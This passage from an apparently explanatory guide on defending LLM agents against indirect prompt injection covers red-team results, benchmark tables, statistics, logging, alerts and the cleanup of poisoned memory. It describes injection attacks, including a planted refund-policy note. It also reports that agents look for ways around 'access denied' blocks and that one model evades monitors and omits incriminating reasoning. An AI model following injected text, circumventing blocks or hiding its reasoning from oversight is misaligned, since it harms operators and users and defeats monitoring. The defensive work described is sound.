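*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from small open models. Attacks adapted to each defence got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues) extended this to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, including spotlighting and several commercial or open-source filters. Most had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against attackers who adapted to them.

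These studies show that a low success rate for fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. The defences may still help, because many real attackers copy old text and never revise it. All the defences tried either to detect misleading text or to keep it from misleading the model. Neither study tested a limit outside the model, such as a refund cap in the payment software.

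Tests on Claude Opus 5 show how much the attacker and the surrounding system can change a result for one model. They use Shade, an automated attacker made by the security company Gray Swan, which makes 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In July 2026 Anthropic published results for Opus 5 alone. In September Anthropic published new results, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1, which included the fallback that sends some requests to the older Opus 4.8:

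| Attacker | What was tested | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Shade | Opus 5 alone | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Older Shade | Opus 5 with the fallback | 2.68% | 27 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | Opus 5 with the fallback | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Stronger Shade | The same, with injection probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

The first increase probably comes mostly from the fallback to Opus 4.8, which had failed 7.03% of the time in the July tests. A classifier meant to prevent misuse for hacking had sent 57% of the requests to that model. The classifier had thus made the product more vulnerable to manipulation, and testing the model alone could not have revealed this.

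The second increase comes from the attacker. Gray Swan trained the new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks, and the success rate rose about 34-fold against the same model in the same scenarios.

The probes, which inspect tool results for injections before the model acts on them, then stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that had succeeded. But in every scenario, an attack still succeeded at least once in 200 attempts, which matters when a single success is enough to steal a password.

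Anthropic regards this as a stress test, not a forecast, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection if they keep trying. That objection is reasonable for a private office assistant but weaker for a code-review agent on GitHub, because an attacker can copy its public workflow file and practise in private. The test also favours the defence in one respect, because Shade had trained against earlier Claude models and did not adapt further to Opus 5.

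### Results for recent models

For comparisons between developers, Anthropic and OpenAI now use Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection. It grew out of a public contest described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The paper's team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the US and British governments' AI institutes. Contestants wrote injections meant to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise a system or move money. For the benchmark, Gray Swan selected attacks that worked on several models.

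In July, Anthropic reported that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with a single attempt and 2.0% of the time with 15 attempts. The best model from another developer, Muse Spark, had a 15-attempt rate of 16.5%, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. Luna was also the only one of five models to follow any of the real GitHub injections that Nakibly and Babo collected, so the benchmark seems to measure something that matters outside the contest.

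Gray Swan has since enlarged the benchmark from 28 scenarios to 37 and added several hundred attacks. The September results from Anthropic and OpenAI use nearly the same collection, of 1,804 and 1,810 attacks:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% |
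| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |

Opus 5 rose from 2.0% to 4.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 20.0% to 27.0%, so the enlarged set appears harder. Anthropic also included its fallback for the first time. Comparing one model's July figure with another's September figure would therefore mislead a buyer.

The comparison between developers has other weaknesses. Anthropic tested its models without its defences specific to prompt injection, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, and other developers' public services may include some safeguards. Models that contestants attacked directly also tend to do worse, because some of the attacks are tailored to them. Anthropic therefore no longer reports scores for its models that were targets in recent contests.

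A single average also hides large differences between surfaces, the ways an agent works, such as writing code or operating a graphical interface. In the tests of Opus 4.6 that VentureBeat reported, injections always failed in one coding environment but often worked on a graphical interface. For Fable 5.1, the 15-attempt rate was 4.1% on graphical interfaces, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% for other tool use.

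The order can change with the attacker. On the benchmark, Fable 5.1 looked almost completely safe in coding, but the stronger Shade attacker succeeded in 56.87% of coding attempts. All those successes came from requests that the fallback had passed to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and followed the injection in none of them. This result is impressive, but the classifier selected which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and the attacks it let through may have been weaker.

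Added safeguards have produced the lowest published attack success rates. In its July browser test, Anthropic used attacks from professional red-teamers, with ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 3.70% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with "auto mode", which combines injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, overstates this result, though the article explains that the zero depends on auto mode. Anthropic's September card explains that the company first developed its browser attacks against Opus 4.7 and then applied them to newer models. If the July test used the same attacks, nobody had adapted them to auto mode.

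### Why 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time and not 3.0%

If each attempt against Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ = 3.0%

Anthropic measured 2.0%. Rounding explains part of the difference, because a true rate of 0.15% would also round to 0.2% and would give 2.2%. The rest probably comes from differences between scenarios.

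If 27 of the 28 scenarios were completely secure and attacks on the other succeeded 5.6% of the time, the average success rate for a single attempt would still be 0.2%. With 15 attempts, at least one attack on the weak scenario would succeed 58% of the time, making the average across all 28 scenarios 2.1%. Further successes against the weak scenario don't raise the total because each scenario is counted as failed only once.

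This division is hypothetical, but Anthropic found the same pattern in its tests on graphical interfaces. Shade succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts against Opus 5. If those successes had been spread evenly and independently across the 14 scenarios, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. Instead, they all came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time. At least one attack succeeded 33.6% of the time in ten attempts and 63% of the time in 100. If the attempts had been independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so the gap from the observed rates grows with more attempts.

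An operator shouldn't calculate the risk from repeated attacks using the success rate of a single attempt. This exaggerates the average risk and hides the scenario in which the defences fail most of the time. If that scenario resembles the operator's own service, the average understates the operator's risk. A test report should list the results for each scenario and identify the worst.

### How much a result of zero can show

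In Shah's log tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the planted command in none of 160 trials. The true rate could still be above zero. The upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval is the rate p at which 160 failed attacks in a row would have a 2.5% chance:

(1 − p)¹⁶⁰ = 0.025

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/160) = 2.3%

The 3 / m rule used earlier for the shop's product reviews gives 1.9%, because it accepts a 5% chance of being wrong on that side. At 2.3%, an agent in a SOC could still obey 23 of 1,000 poisoned events.

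Even this limit assumes that the trials were independent. Shah used 32 attack texts and ran each five times. If a model always responds to the same text in the same way, the test contains only 32 pieces of information:

| Result with no successes | Number counted | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, if only different texts count | 32 texts | 10.9% |
| Opus 5 in the browser with auto mode | 129 scenarios | 2.8% |
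| Sonnet 4.6, if every trial counts | 160 trials | 2.3% |
| Fable 5.1's own answers to the stronger Shade | 2,826 requests | 0.13% |

For the browser, the rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed.

A team needs about 370 independent trials without a successful attack to show a success rate below 1%, and about 3,700 to show a rate below 0.1%. New scenarios add more information than repeats of old ones. The result applies only to attacks like those tested, so no number of trials with old attacks can show that a new kind would fail. OpenAI similarly warns that an observed rate of zero in its own results does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

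### Keeping records that can explain an incident

After release, the operator needs records that show what the model read and what the system then did. An ordinary chat log isn't enough, because it usually leaves out the retrieved documents, the tool results and the system prompt. For each response, the operator should keep:

- the complete context, in the order the model received it
- the provenance of each part, meaning where it came from and who could have written it
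- the exact versions of the model, chat template, tool descriptions and filters, with the decoding settings
- the name of any fallback model that gave the answer
- every action the model proposed, with the result of each check
- what a reviewer saw before approving an action

With these records, an investigator can run the same request again with one part removed. If, over enough repetitions, the assistant issues the improper refund only when the delivery note is included, the note is the likely cause. The investigator can then use provenance to find every other conversation that contained text from whoever wrote the note.

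Anthropic's review of its four incidents shows the value of keeping records for a long time. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents, but the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic did not find the fourth incident, from January 2026, until August, when it was collecting transcripts for an outside evaluator. If it had deleted its records after 90 days, it could not have found that incident.

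Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, selected 9.2 million of them. Claude reviewed those and found no further cases of similar or greater severity. A business with fewer records can use the same two stages, first running a simple search for a suspicious sender or phrase and then reading the matches more closely.

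Keeping full records also creates a store of customers' private data and attackers' text. The operator should restrict who can open the records and replace passwords and card numbers with labels before storage. Any model that searches the records will read the attackers' text again, so it should have no tools that can change anything.

### Choosing alerts

Alerts work best on events that ordinary software can observe, such as an email to an address the company has never used, a refund just below the limit, or a tool called in an unusual order. A sudden rise in refusals, or in security alerts that the triage model labels benign, can also trigger an alert.

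An attempt to get around a block should also trigger an alert, and the operator should stop it. It isn't proof of an injection, though, because agents sometimes do this without an attacker. OpenAI tested how agents respond to warnings in their working environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These were mostly low-stakes situations, without the usual system-level controls.

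A model's written reasoning is a poor basis for alerts. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that it can sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers tell it to. Although these tests deliberately pushed the model to hide what it was doing, they are a good reason to monitor commands and messages, which the surrounding software records regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning.

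OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, and says this takes considerable computing power. Its internal monitoring can page staff who are authorised to stop the work. A smaller operator needs a simpler version of this arrangement, with a named person to handle each serious alert and a switch that removes the agent's tools without shutting down the whole service. The furniture shop could then turn off refunds and still answer questions about deliveries.

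An attack that hides an intrusion may trigger no alert, so a SOC has to look for it. It can regularly send known malicious test events through the live system, some with planted text, and count how many the model labels benign. If the number rises from two in 50 to nine in 50, something has probably changed. When another detector exposes an intruder, the SOC should also reopen every alert that the model dismissed on the same machines, which may reveal a planted message that nobody noticed.

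### Retesting after a change

A newer or more capable model isn't always harder to manipulate. Anthropic reported in July that, in the browser tests without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts on Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% on the more capable Mythos 5. A team that switched from Sonnet 5 to Mythos 5 to improve its agent could have made successful attacks about 32 times as common. With auto mode, no attacks succeeded against either model.

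Models also change quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared about ten weeks after the system card for Fable 5.1. An operator should therefore stay on one model version where the supplier allows it, and run the tests before moving to a new one.

Smaller changes can matter as much, such as a new tool, a revised system prompt, a different filter threshold or another fallback model. Some are easy to overlook. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan labelled certain runs as "without thinking" (without the reasoning some models write before answering) when the models had been thinking. The API's default setting had changed, and the test software hadn't set the option explicitly. If a specialist company can miss such a change, a furniture shop can too, so its test should record the settings the model actually used.

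A retest needs enough trials to detect a difference. Suppose the old version failed once in 160 trials and the new one failed five times. If the two were equally secure, the six failures would divide at least that unevenly about 22% of the time:

(2 + 12) / 2⁶ = 22%

Here 2 is the number of ways all six failures could fall on one version, and 12 is the number of ways they could split five to one. On this evidence, the shop shouldn't conclude that the new version is worse, but it shouldn't release that version either. It should run more trials, starting with the scenarios that failed.

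The team should add every real attack to the test set after removing any private data from the attack. Rerunning these tests catches old faults that return, while people or automated tools try new attacks to find new faults.

### Clearing poisoned memory

Restarting an agent doesn't remove an injection that it has saved, as the MemoryTrap attack showed. Cleaning up after such an attack takes several steps:

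1. Stop the agent from writing to memory or using tools, and save a copy of its current memory for the investigation.
2. Use the provenance records to find the first poisoned note and everything the agent later wrote with that note in its context.
3. Restore the memory, settings and tool descriptions from a copy made before that note.
4. Add back only later notes that came from trusted sources, such as a delivery date from the shop's own software.
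5. Replace any passwords or keys the agent could reach, and check the actions it took in the meantime.
6. Repeat the original attack in a test copy before turning the tools back on.

The second step is the hardest. Suppose a customer plants a note saying that the shop refunds all late deliveries in full. The shop's assistant reads the note and writes a summary of the refund policy, which another agent then copies. If the shop deletes only the note, the false policy remains in the summary and the copy. A search for the planted text would miss both because neither repeats the customer's wording.

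Without a record of where each note came from, the shop has to discard everything the agents wrote after 3 March. Daily copies make that loss tolerable. Asking the model to identify its own poisoned notes is risky because it would have to read them, and a false policy may look like an ordinary one.

### What human review can catch

A random check by people is good at finding common mistakes and bad at finding rare attacks. If attackers manipulate five of the month's 10,000 conversations and a reviewer reads a random 1% of them, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is

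1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

Even a reviewer who reads half the conversations would have about a 3% chance of missing all five. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on cases that alerts flag, and also read a small random sample to estimate what the alerts miss.

A reviewer who sees the right conversation may still accept a convincing false summary. The operator can measure how often this happens by adding known manipulated cases to the review queue. If reviewers catch 14 of 20, the operator should assume they miss roughly a third, and more if they knew they were being tested.

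Approval requests are also limited because someone or something has to decide when to ask. OpenAI gives Astra a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval. In the office tests, the policy cut unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was about the same without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). This is probably because the model has to recognise an action as risky before it asks. Ordinary code should therefore require approval for the few actions that could do serious harm, so that the request reaches a person even when the model does not recognise the risk.
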